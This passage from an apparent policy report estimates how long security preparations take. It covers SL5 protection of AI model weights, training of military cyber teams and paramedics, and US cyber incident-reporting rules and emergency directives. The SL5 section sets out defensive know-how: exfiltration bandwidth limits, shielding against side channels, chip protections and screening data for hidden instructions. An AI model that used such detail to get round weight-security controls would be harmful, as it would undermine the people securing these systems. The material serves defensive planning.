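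The company's most sensitive work would run on a network with no connection to the outside world. The model's weights would be kept there in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take 231 days, even for an undetected thief using the whole capacity. The same connection could still carry about 17,000 words of the model's answers every second.

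Anything too large for that limit would have to leave on encrypted disks. A company that trains one model across several sites would therefore have to redesign its training or find a single site with enough power for all its chips. A new site may need electrical transformers, which can take two and a half years to arrive.

For physical security, the computers would sit in rooms that meet an applicable part of the US rules for handling secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling would form one unbroken barrier, with no gaps around pipes and cables. Shielding would stop radio signals from escaping, and filters on the power supply would hide changes in power use that can reveal what a computer is doing. The racks that hold the weights would need their own shielding that cuts signal power by a factor of ten billion. To add an unbroken barrier to a working data centre, builders would probably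 have to empty the hall and reroute its power and cooling.

AI chips would have to keep the weights encrypted except during calculation, refuse to run unapproved code and resist physical tampering. They would also have to stop the computer they are plugged into from reading their memory, in case attackers control that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on another processor for this protection, and commercial designs generally do not guard against physical attacks.

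Chip designers have to include such features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A company that asks later must wait for another generation of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that designing a chip takes 18 months, producing it in volume takes another 12, and delivering and installing it takes six. To have the chips working by the end of 2028, the AI company would have needed to make its request by the end of 2025, before the draft standard existed. To have them working by the end of 2029, it would have to ask by the end of 2026.

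**Personnel.** Every job would get one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a long form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and investigators would also interview staff at the top two levels and their references. Only people at the highest level could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which requires ten people at 36 hours each, not counting escorts for repair technicians. A company that starts vetting after a warning may find that some of its key engineers do not pass, and it can't undo the access they already had.

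**Supply chain.** A spy who alters a chip at the factory could install a back door that bypasses all the other protections. Companies would therefore check their suppliers and the suppliers' own suppliers, write security terms into contracts, and examine equipment with methods such as X-rays before using it. A company that bought its chips under ordinary contracts could still inspect them later, but it would have to take them out of service and might never find out who had handled them.

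Data counts as a supply too, because attackers can hide instructions or harmful patterns in text that a model reads. Incoming data would stay in a separate area until it passed screening.

### Six months to switch over

The Task Force does not ask companies to work under all these restrictions now. It wants them to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to, and Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the aim as three to six months. The draft does not list the steps of the switch, but its requirements suggest roughly this division:

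| Stream | Ready before the decision | Done in the six months |
|---|---|---|
| Network | a large enough site, encryption devices, limits on outgoing data | cut outside connections, move the weights in, delete other copies |
| Physical | shielded rooms and racks, secure entrances | remove wireless devices, begin full guarding |
| Machine | chips with the security features | turn the features on, test and approve all code |
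| Personnel | enough vetted staff | withdraw everyone else's access |
| Supply chain | inspected equipment, suitable contracts | stop unscreened data from entering |

Deleting the other copies may be harder than it sounds. In a talk called *Security*, the head of the Task Force said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops. Companies also create copies when they save checkpoints during training so that they can resume after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do not cover the protection of checkpoints well enough.

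If the Task Force meets its target of 2028 or 2029, SL5's time to availability will be four to five years from when RAND defined it. Time to deployment would then be at most six months for a company that has prepared. Nobody has estimated the time to coverage. If all the leading companies had prepared and decided to deploy at the same time, they could finish in the same six months, but a company that had not prepared would still need years.

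Even a six-month switch is slow compared with a fast takeoff. If the takeoff lasted three months, a company that began the switch on the first day would still be moving its weights when the takeoff ended. If it lasted a year, the company's models would be exposed for the first half. Companies therefore need to choose an earlier trigger for the switch, such as AI systems being able to do a set share of their research unaided. Otherwise they will face the decision when slowing their own work would set them back the most.

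### What the option costs

The draft contains no cost figures. The one public estimate comes from Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, who put the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars in a proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP).

To see when preparing is worthwhile, let *K* be the extra cost of a site, chips and staff that meet SL5, *A* the cost of working under SL5, mostly from slower research, and *p* the chance that the company will ever need it. Full deployment from the start costs *K* + *A*. Building now and activating SL5 only if needed costs *K* + *pA* on average.

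Suppose *K* is $3 billion, *A* is $10 billion and *p* is 25%. Full deployment then costs $13 billion, and the option has an expected cost of $5.5 billion. The option is worth buying, compared with doing nothing, if *pL* > *K* + *pA*, where *L* is the damage it would prevent if the need arose. Here, *L* has to exceed $22 billion. The calculation leaves out the cost of upkeep. The draft would have companies rescreen their most trusted staff every 13 months, and they would have to buy the right features again in each new generation of chips.

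A company may decline to pay even when the option is worthwhile for society. If a foreign government stole a model and used it against American infrastructure, most of the damage would fall on other people. Nevo adds that a company falls behind its competitors if it is the only one spending heavily on security. This is his main argument for government involvement.

### Nevo's sprint

Nevo proposes a national programme lasting two to three years, which the White House would coordinate across defence, intelligence, energy and other agencies. The aim is again to make SL5 achievable, without requiring companies to adopt it immediately. The government would fund research into secure chips and software and help companies to screen staff. Agencies such as the National Security Agency would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them.

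The data centres would be developed in three stages. A feasibility study would first determine the construction requirements and whether existing buildings could be adapted. The government would then build small pilot sites that could run models but not train large ones. Finally, government and industry would build full-scale facilities, which the government would own and a partnership would operate, as with American national laboratories.

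The pilot sites look like especially good value. If a company discovered after training that its model was dangerous, it could move the model to a pilot site while engineers finished the larger ones. But it could not train the next model there.

Nevo expects the programme to take two to three years, but that may not include the full-scale sites, since work on them would start only after the pilots succeeded. An older forum summary, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, estimated that the research and development alone would take perhaps five years.

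### Commitments and standards so far

Companies have promised much less than SL5. When Nevo wrote in 2025, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and he found no concrete security commitment from OpenAI even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described some developers as committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3. Others had made no public commitment. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the Task Force's draft, but this does not bind their companies.

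Official standards are also at an early stage, and the first one leaves out most of the slow measures. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST released a draft of its voluntary *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which covers computing systems, for comment until 25 September. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that NIST left buildings, power and cooling equipment, supply chains and personnel to a related initiative. NIST's July workshop (NIST 2026) did include a session on construction and physical security.

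Companies building now can't wait for those standards. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Companies may have to rebuild any large data centre that opens without it, or stop using the site for work that needs protection from state attackers.

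### Whether it can work

The draft expresses doubt that private vetting can be good enough, because a company cannot see everything a government can. Some American states restrict how employers may monitor staff, and it is unclear how to screen foreign employees to the same standard. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its secure rooms, which may provide less assurance than a government inspection. Reliable screening for malicious data depends on research breakthroughs that may not come.

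Long-distance links are another uncertainty. Sites outside the enclaves could communicate through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers so that one flaw would not expose the traffic. Even this might not stop a state, in which case training across distant sites may be impossible under SL5 or may depend on couriers carrying disks.

Some of the slow work may be avoidable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that engineers could add enclosures and jammers to an existing data centre to protect against leaking signals, and that the cost of making the parts is no obstacle. Inspectors would have to check these additions for tampering. If this works, a company that did not build shielded halls could still contain radio signals, but the retrofit would not supply the security features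 missing from its chips.

The objection that matters most to companies is probably that research would slow down. In the enclaves, researchers could not try out code interactively, because each program would need testing and approval first. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data, which some thought cheap and very useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to ordinary work. The Task Force's compromise is to let AI models run experiments in confined machines outside the enclaves. Nevo replies that having the tools without activating them slows nobody down. That is largely true of walls and chips, but less true of vetting and of fitting all training into one site, which affect a company's work before it activates anything.

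Other critics doubt that any company can keep out a determined state. IAPS points out that foreign spies often break into even high-security government systems. A few of RAND's experts thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation, while others thought SL3 would be enough against everyone.

The best answer so far is a narrower design. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposed SL5 sites that only run trained models. Data would pass through devices that physically allow it to flow in only one direction, and engineers would prove mathematically that critical parts behave as intended. RAND now says that companies or governments can build such sites with proven technology. The sites would have few connections, fixed software and restricted entry, so they suit emergency services and national security better than a public chatbot or a research laboratory.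 Nobody has yet tested one against a real intelligence service.

More flexible protection is further off. In 2024 RAND recommended developing hardware modules that would hold the weights and let only approved calculations use them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed modules for protecting weights as a research goal.

A defence that only delays a theft is still useful, because stolen weights lose value with age. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival that knew the newer methods could train an equally good model two years later with an eighth of the computing power. Those methods can leak through conversations and conference talks, which shielded rooms don't prevent. Protecting them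 would mean restricting researchers' travel and dividing knowledge among teams. The paper advises companies that may eventually want this protection to plan the slow parts now, including buildings and staff vetting.

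## Training people: military cyber teams and paramedics

A data centre that meets SL5 still needs vetted people to run it, and training specialists can take as long as constructing the building. The US military took about six years to plan, train and certify 133 teams of cyber specialists. Six months after it certified the last team, many teams no longer had enough trained members.

### Building the Cyber Mission Force

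US Cyber Command runs the American military's operations on computer networks. In 2012 the Defense Department drew up plans for its Cyber Mission Force, whose teams defend military networks, protect the country against serious cyberattacks and carry out attacks in support of other commands. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps supply its roughly 6,200 people.

GAO's *DOD Training* (2019) describes four phases of training for military cyber teams. Each service first teaches recruits a military job, which may have little to do with computers. Recruits then take foundational courses for one role on a team. An intelligence analyst must pass 14 of these courses, which can last one to eight weeks each. In the third phase, the whole team trains together and must prove itself in an exercise or a real operation. The fourth phase keeps skills up to date. A team must certify again every two years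 and after replacing half of its members.

Cyber Command saved time by using schools that already existed, and the National Security Agency (NSA) taught most of the foundational courses. Even so, progress took years:

| Date | Progress of the 133 teams |
|---|---|
| 2013 | training begins |
| June 2016 | 46 teams fully operational |
| October 2016 | all teams initially operational, with about 5,000 people |
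| September 2017 | all Army teams fully operational |
| October 2017 | all Navy teams fully operational |
| January 2018 | all Marine Corps teams fully operational |
| May 2018 | all Air Force teams, and so all 133, fully operational |

The June 2016 figure comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM's Force Takes Shape*, and the later dates for each service come from Bertuca (2018), *U.S. military cyber teams fully operational*. Officials said the October 2016 milestone, initial operating capability, meant that teams could carry out their basic mission, but did not measure their readiness for combat (European-Security's *All Cyber Mission Force Teams Achieve Initial Operating Capability*).

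Time to availability was about a year, from the plan to the start of training. Time to deployment was at most about three and a half years, since training began in 2013 and 46 cyber teams were fully operational by June 2016. Time to coverage was at least 23 months, during which the last 87 teams qualified at slightly under four a month.

### Certified teams that were not ready

By November 2018 many of the 133 teams fell short of Cyber Command's readiness standards. GAO found several causes. The services had moved trained people from one team to another, which weakened the teams they left. New members waited a long time for security clearances, and busy teams had little time to train. Cyber Command's leaders had also put meeting the certification deadline ahead of readiness.

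The certification may have been too lenient. Cyber Command sent its own assessors to about half of the teams, and the services assessed the rest. Some assessors were in the same chain of command as the team they were assessing.

Unlike a software patch, a cyber team's training has to be repeated as members leave. The Pentagon admits that operators might spend three years in a cyber post before having to move to an unrelated one, where their skills faded. Many left for private companies instead. GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) reports that a new arrival at Cyber Command may need 18 months or more of training before starting work. If training takes 18 months and counts towards the posting, a three-year posting leaves 18 months of work and a five-year posting leaves 42. The Army was moving to five-year tours for its cyber teams in late 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

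Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral who has campaigned for a separate cyber service, used to say that the military had too few cyber staff. He changed his mind after someone from the NSA told him that the numbers were closer to sufficient than he had implied. He said in a Foundation for Defense of Democracies press call that the force lacks "masters", the grade above apprentice and journeyman (FDD (2026)). That shortage takes longest to fix because a master needs years of practice after training courses.

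### Fifteen seats a year

Interactive on-net operators, who work inside an opponent's network, take the longest to train. GAO found that they need between one and nearly three years to qualify, and that training each one costs $220,000 to $500,000. The Navy and the Air Force require them to serve three more years after training. The Army had no clear rule on how long they must serve, and some of its officers left soon after qualifying.

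To qualify for that role, people had to pass an NSA course on which the Army had only 15 seats a year, and half of its students failed (Breaking Defense). That produced seven or eight operators a year. If each stayed for three years after qualifying, the Army could never have more than about 22 at once, however many recruits it found. Stephen Fogarty, then head of Army Cyber Command, told senators that choosing better candidates would eventually double the numbers. With 15 seats, nearly every student would have to pass. The Air Force had a much lower failure rate because it sent more experienced people.

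The number of staff who can certify trainees is another limit. Fogarty's successor, Maria Barrett, listed it as a factor in readiness, along with school places and the number of real operations to learn from.

Part-time soldiers take even longer to train. In 2017 Cyber Command endorsed another 21 teams from the Army's reserves, with a deadline of September 2024. Reservists usually train for one weekend a month and two weeks a year, about 38 days in total. A single eight-week course takes 40 working days, so most reservists have to get leave from their employers.

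### Paramedics

American ambulance services face the same limits on a smaller scale. An emergency medical technician (EMT), who can give oxygen, perform resuscitation and use a defibrillator, trains for roughly 150 to 200 hours. A paramedic, who can also give many more drugs, insert breathing tubes and interpret heart tracings, first qualifies as an EMT and then trains for roughly 1,000 to 1,800 hours. Paramedic training usually takes one to two years because many students keep working.

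Much of that time is supervised practice in hospitals and on ambulances. At the end, the student leads real emergency calls while an experienced paramedic watches and steps in if necessary. An ambulance has room for only one or two students, so a college can't double its classes unless it finds twice as many crews willing to teach.

Accreditors expect each course to keep at least 70% of its students and to get at least 70% of its graduates through the certification exam. A course that barely met both standards would turn 100 beginners into 49 paramedics. For a service that needs more paramedics, time to availability is zero because the courses already exist. Time to deployment is the one to two years until the first extra class graduates, and time to coverage depends on how many students the working crews can teach.

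### Why doubling the intake hurts at first

A simple model captures what the two cases have in common. Let *I* be the number of trainees who start each year, *p* the share who pass, *L* the years of training, *r* the number of trainees one experienced person can teach, and *d* the share of trained staff who leave each year. If *S* is the number of trained staff, then

staff on duty = *S* − (*I* × *L*) / *r*

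trained staff next year = *S* × (1 − *d*) + *p* × (the intake of *L* years earlier)

Suppose a service has 1,000 trained people and loses 10% of them a year. Training takes two years, 80% of trainees pass, and each teacher has five trainees. Those who fail do so at the end. Taking in 125 trainees a year keeps the service at 1,000, since 100 people graduate and 100 leave. There are 250 trainees at any time, so 50 trained people are teaching and 950 are on duty. After a warning, the service doubles its intake to 250 a year.

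| Year | Trainees | Trained staff | Teaching | On duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 250 | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| 1 | 375 | 1,000 | 75 | 925 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 500 | 1,190 | 100 | 1,090 |

For two years the service has fewer people on duty than if it had done nothing, and it makes up for the lost work only early in the fourth year. Overwork could make this worse by causing more people to leave. If departures rose from 10% to 13% in the first two years, 870 people would be on duty in year 2 and 944 at the start of year 3, still below the original 950.

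If the danger were six months away, the same service should instead suspend all classes. That would put the 50 teachers back on duty at once, a gain of about 5%, but the service would later be missing a class of graduates. A larger intake helps only if it starts at least two years before the deadline, and preferably more than three.

### What shortens the wait

Giving the simpler work to people with less training saves the most time. The Army concluded that not every on-net operator needed the NSA's course (Breaking Defense). Fogarty said that a shorter operators' course got people "on mission much sooner", and that instructors could then watch them at work and choose the best for the NSA (Federal News Network). Ambulance services divide work in a similar way when they pair an EMT with a paramedic. If assistants could do a fifth of the work in the example after a six-week course, they could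 free up as much time as 190 trained people provide, within about two months.

People who already have some of the skills can skip courses. Between 2013 and 2018, about 700 members of the Cyber Mission Force asked for exemptions, and about 85% of them got at least one. Cyber Command granted more than 1,400 exemptions in total, or two to three for each successful applicant. If the skipped courses averaged two weeks, each person saved only about five weeks out of 18 months. Under agreements from 2024 and 2025, the Army's own school courses now fully qualify some soldiers as analysts, without the extra training they used to need (U.S. Army's *Agreements streamline work role qualifications for Army cyber warriors*).

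Shortening a course can also move some of the training elsewhere. In 2022 the general who led the Army's cyber school acknowledged that some graduates had arrived at their teams unprepared, and the school was developing an additional course for them (Defense One, 2022).

Former staff can return to work faster than beginners can train. In March 2020, as Covid spread, the British regulator of paramedics opened a temporary register for people who had left the profession in the previous three years. In the example, 300 people would have left in that time. If a fifth of them came back, the service would gain 60 people within weeks, while doubling the intake would add nobody for two years. But the service can call these people back only once, and those who left longest ago will have lost the most skill.

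Simulators ease the shortage of supervised practice. In a 2014 trial by the American council of nursing regulators, nursing schools replaced up to half of their students' clinical hours with simulation. These students did as well on their licensing exam as those who trained in the usual way. Simulation didn't make the course shorter, but it let schools train more students with the same number of hospital places. The trial's results may not apply to paramedics, because a mannequin in a classroom is easier to treat than a patient trapped in a car.

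Pay may help as well. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a bonus based on a cyber operator's skill. By October more than 21% of the Cyber Mission Force had earned higher qualifications, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* (2026). Some of them would have done so anyway, and the Pentagon gave no figure for a typical four-month period. The scheme would also have cut other troops' pay by $100 to $1,000 a month, so the Pentagon let them keep the old bonuses for a year.

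Larger reforms are also slow. Cyber Command plans a centre that could quickly write a short course when a new method of attack appears. It will be minimally ready late in fiscal 2028 and fully operational in fiscal 2031, according to The Record's *Don't call it Cyber Command 2.0*. A separate cyber service could take up to 18 months to reach its first operating stage and cost up to $11 billion to set up, according to estimates cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). Its recruits would still have to complete the training.

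### Whether AI agents can do the work

An AI agent that can do a task needs no classroom training, and a company can run a thousand copies of it on the day it buys access. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants to rely more on technology and use skilled staff "in a much more effective way" (Graham (2026), in *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*).

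Evidence so far shows security teams using AI mainly as an assistant. *LLMs in the SOC* (2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months while working in a security operations centre, where staff watch networks for signs of attack. The analysts mostly asked it to explain commands and other technical records or to improve their writing, and they made the important decisions themselves. Models have improved a lot since then, so analysts may now delegate more.

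Even a much better agent leaves some cases to people. Suppose a centre gets 1,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs 15 minutes for each, which makes 250 hours of work a day. If an agent settles 95% of the alerts and passes the rest to senior analysts, who need 45 minutes for each, the work falls to 37.5 hours. If attackers with similar agents then cause ten times as many alerts, it rises to 375 hours, all of it for senior staff. Anthropic's Glasswing project ran into a similar limit when its model found flaws much faster than outside experts could check them.

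Emergency dispatch offers an older but more rigorous test. In a Copenhagen trial published in 2021, a program monitored emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and alerted the dispatcher in a randomly chosen half of the suspected cases. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The program alone detected more cardiac arrests than unaided dispatchers did, so part of the problem was that dispatchers did not always act on its alerts. Today's models would probably do better, but dispatchers would still have to learn when to trust them, and someone would still have to drive to the patient.

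AI therefore adds to what staff must learn. In November 2026 the Pentagon made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff (Vincent 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). Using agents for routine work can also keep beginners from becoming experts, because they learn on routine cases. An employer that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately but may not notice for several years that nobody is qualified to replace its senior analysts.

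## New law and emergency orders: cyber rules in the United States and Europe

Governments can also order private organisations to defend themselves, but the legal process can take as long as training specialists. In March 2022 President Joe Biden signed a law that requires hospitals, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. In November 2026 operators still did not have to comply, because the detailed rules were unfinished. By contrast, a US agency imposed a similar duty on pipeline companies within three weeks of an attack on a fuel pipeline in May 2021.

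### From a bill to a duty

A bill that passes both houses of Congress becomes a statute when the president signs it. Many statutes set only the aims and leave the details to an agency, which settles them through rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) outlines the usual procedure. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites public comments. After considering them, it publishes a final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later. The White House reviews important rules before publication, and this review can take up to 90 days. Some duties start later, on compliance dates set in the rule.

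People affected by a rule can sue to stop it. A court may strike the rule down if the agency skipped a step or failed to answer a serious objection, so careful agencies spend months on the public comments. The comments can also improve a rule, because companies know things about their own equipment that officials don't.

The US Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule for ships and ports moved fairly quickly by these standards. It needed no new statute because a 2002 port security law already gave the Coast Guard the power to issue it. The rule applies only to owners who already had to keep security plans.

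| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | February 2024 | 0 |
| Final rule | 17 January 2025 | 11 |
| Owners must report incidents | 16 July 2025 | 17 |
| Staff must have finished their first training | 12 January 2026 | 23 |
| Owners must have submitted a cybersecurity plan | 16 July 2027 | 41 |

Reporting an incident takes little preparation, so owners had to start doing that first. Before submitting a plan, an owner has to appoint a cybersecurity officer and assess its systems. The Coast Guard allowed 30 months for this. After shipping companies described how hard the work would be, the agency asked for comments on giving American ships another two to five years.

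### Waiting for the incident-reporting rule

The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require organisations to tell CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, about a serious incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24. CISA can then recognise that several attacks belong to one campaign and warn the likely next victims. Congress passed the law partly because voluntary reporting had left the government unaware of major attacks, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*.

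The statute set the 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines but left CISA to define who must report and which incidents count. CISA published its proposal on 4 April 2024, two years after the signing. It would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, made up of all those above the official size limit for a small business and some smaller ones. The estimated cost to industry is $1.4 billion over 11 years, or about $400 a year for each organisation.

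That is a modest sum, but hundreds of comments arrived. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes the main objections. Many companies wanted CISA to drop the size test, and some warned that the agency would be overwhelmed by reports of little value. Others feared that attackers would target a government store of reports on companies' unrepaired weaknesses.

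Companies also objected to reporting the same attack several times. A pipeline terminal at a port might have to notify the Coast Guard "without delay", CISA within 24 hours under a separate proposed rule, and CISA again within 72 hours under CIRCIA. CIRCIA exempts organisations that already send a "substantially similar" report to another agency, if that agency has agreed to share it with CISA. But CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule named no existing requirement that would qualify. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)).

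The statutory deadline for the final rule was October 2025. CISA missed it and moved its target to May 2026, then to September. In February 2026 it announced another round of public meetings, but a funding lapse at its parent department delayed them until June. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that companies could still lobby officials there, and that such reviews have often taken only a few weeks.

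This review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, so the time to availability had already reached about 56 months. If the review takes the full 90 days, it will end on 30 December, and costly rules normally take effect 60 days after publication. The duty to report would then begin around March 2027, five years after Biden signed the law.

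Some of the delay was bad luck, such as the funding lapse. The dispute over who must report was more predictable, and Congress could have settled it in the statute, although the bill might then have taken longer to pass. While the rule was pending, CISA put a better reporting form online on 9 November. This required no rulemaking because only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

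### Three weeks for the pipelines

On 7 May 2021 the public learned that criminals had attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for a week and paid a $4.4 million ransom. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, announced a binding directive on 27 May (Fortune, 2021). It took effect the next day, 21 days after the attack became public. The directive required companies that TSA judged critical to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and look for weaknesses in their systems. A second directive, with detailed technical measures, followed on 20 July (Locke Lord's *Developments in Energy Pipeline Security* (2021)).

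TSA could move this fast because it already had the legal power. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, Congress had authorised TSA in 2007 to regulate pipeline security, but the agency had relied on voluntary guidelines. Another provision lets it skip public comment in an emergency. TSA also knew which companies to contact, because it had been visiting the roughly 100 involved for years. Without a statute or a list of companies, it would have faced much the same process as CISA.

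The first directive mostly asked companies for information and a contact person. The second told them how to protect their systems and drew harsh criticism. Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, said TSA had "screwed this up" in every sense, according to The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism*. Another specialist called the directive "an alphabet soup of buzzwords".

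Detailed instructions may suit an office better than a pipeline. If a rule gives every company a fixed number of days to install a patch, an office can restart its computers overnight, but a pipeline operator may have to stop the flow of fuel to restart a pump controller. A rule could instead require companies to keep an intruder in the office network from reaching the pumps, and let each company propose how. In the summer of 2022, TSA revised the directive along these lines, setting required results and giving companies more choice of method.

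The second directive came 74 days after the attack, and a usable version came about 14 months after it, which is still only about a quarter of the time CIRCIA has taken so far. Issuing a rule first and correcting it later was therefore the quicker way to get a workable one, but for a year companies spent effort on measures that some of them thought made pipelines less secure.

By October 2021 TSA was planning similar directives for railways and aviation. Senators asked it to reconsider using emergency powers without an immediate threat, and warned that companies might waste time reporting trivial incidents (Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Members Raise Concerns About TSA’s Rushed Cybersecurity Rules* (2021)). Three Republican senators also asked an inspector general to examine how TSA had made the pipeline rules, according to The Washington Times (2021).

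### Turning an emergency order into a permanent rule

A TSA security directive of this kind expires after a year unless an oversight board ratifies it, so the agency has kept renewing its directives. The Congressional Research Service counts more than twenty for pipelines and railways since 2021, presumably including renewals, because GAO counts five directives that TSA has revised and extended.

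Two railway companies challenged the rail directives in court, arguing that a threat lasting for years is not an emergency and that TSA should therefore have asked for comments. In *Grand Trunk Corporation v. TSA*, a federal appeals court rejected the challenge, relying only on what TSA had written in the directives and not on the classified evidence the agency had submitted. The ruling came on 21 August 2025 (Bott (2025), in *7th Circ. Backs TSA's Cybersecurity Rules For Railroads*), almost three years after the first of those directives. Until then, companies were spending money on measures a court might have cancelled.

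TSA has lost a similar case. In 2020 it proposed that airports physically screen their own workers, and allowed only the airport operators to comment. It adopted the measure in 2023, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it because it had not consulted the public, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Behind Closed Doors No More*.

Since 2022 TSA has been trying to replace the directives with an ordinary rule, which would not expire. It issued a preliminary notice that year and a full proposal in November 2024, and accepted comments until 5 February 2025. The rule was still not final in June 2026, more than five years after the Colonial attack, so the protection of American pipelines still depends on orders that TSA has to renew every year. The rule would cover about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators and cost them $2.14 billion over ten years. That averages $730,000 a year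 for each operator, although bus companies would only have to report incidents and would pay far less.

### Eight days for federal agencies

The US government can give orders to its own agencies even faster. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that gave CISA 30 days to issue directives protecting federal computers (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). CISA published Binding Operational Directive 26-04 eight days later, on 10 June. It probably started writing the text before Trump signed the order, since the directive builds on two earlier directives, from 2019 and 2021, and on years of discussion with agencies.

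CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaces a single ranking by severity with four questions about each flaw:

- Can people outside the agency's network reach the affected machine?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have already exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said a flaw with three or more of these attributes must be patched within three days. For less dangerous flaws, the deadline is 14 or 60 days (SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*), or the next scheduled upgrade.

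Suppose a flaw in a public web server lets attackers take partial control with a fully automated attack. This flaw has two of the attributes. If CISA adds it to the catalogue, it has three, and the agency has three days to fix it. Taking the server off the internet would bring the count back to two and allow more time. In some of the most urgent cases, the agency must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch.

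Few organisations now patch within three days, but only a small share of flaws are that urgent. CISA found that 1% of federal agencies' flaws were, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Butera expects agencies to cope despite recent cuts to their budgets and staff.

CISA's directive gave agencies until 7 August to update their policies and requires them to begin meeting its new deadlines, including the three-day one, on 7 December 2026, 188 days after Trump's order. Cloud companies that sell to the government follow the rules of FedRAMP, a certification programme that had planned to make similar patching rules compulsory in June 2027. FedRAMP (2026) brought that date forward to 7 December 2026 and will withdraw certification from companies that still do not comply after 7 March 2027.

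CISA can only encourage organizations outside the civilian agencies to follow the directive. It does not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. It also does not directly bind states, private companies or contractors, although agencies must review their contracts and may add the requirements to them (Inside Privacy). A power company can therefore take months to fix a flaw that a federal agency must fix within days.

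### What the emergency routes give up

| | CIRCIA's reporting rule | First pipeline directive | BOD 26-04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to availability | about 56 months by November 2026, and unfinished | 21 days | 8 days |
| Time to deployment | at least 30 days after publication | none | 58 days for new policies, 180 for the patching deadlines |
| Time to coverage | unknown | immediate for the legal duty, longer for the work | 180 days for agencies, 270 for the last cloud providers |
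| Who has to comply | about 316,000 organisations | about 100 companies | federal civilian agencies |
| Public comment | hundreds of submissions | none | none |
| How long it lasts | until a new rule or law replaces it | one year, unless renewed or ratified | until CISA withdraws it |

The two quick orders took little time partly because they cover few organisations, all of which were already under the agency's authority. Trump's executive order could not create such authority over AI companies. It asked officials to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models ten days later, he had to rely on export-control law, which did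 not clearly apply.

Governments could keep some of the benefits of consultation by consulting companies before an emergency. An agency could publish a draft directive, collect objections from the companies it would cover, and test the measures with a few volunteers. After an attack, it would only have to adjust the text and issue it. TSA might have learned this way what was wrong with its second directive before companies had to follow it. Congress would still have to grant the emergency power in advance, and an old draft may not suit a new kind of attack.

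### Staged dates in Europe

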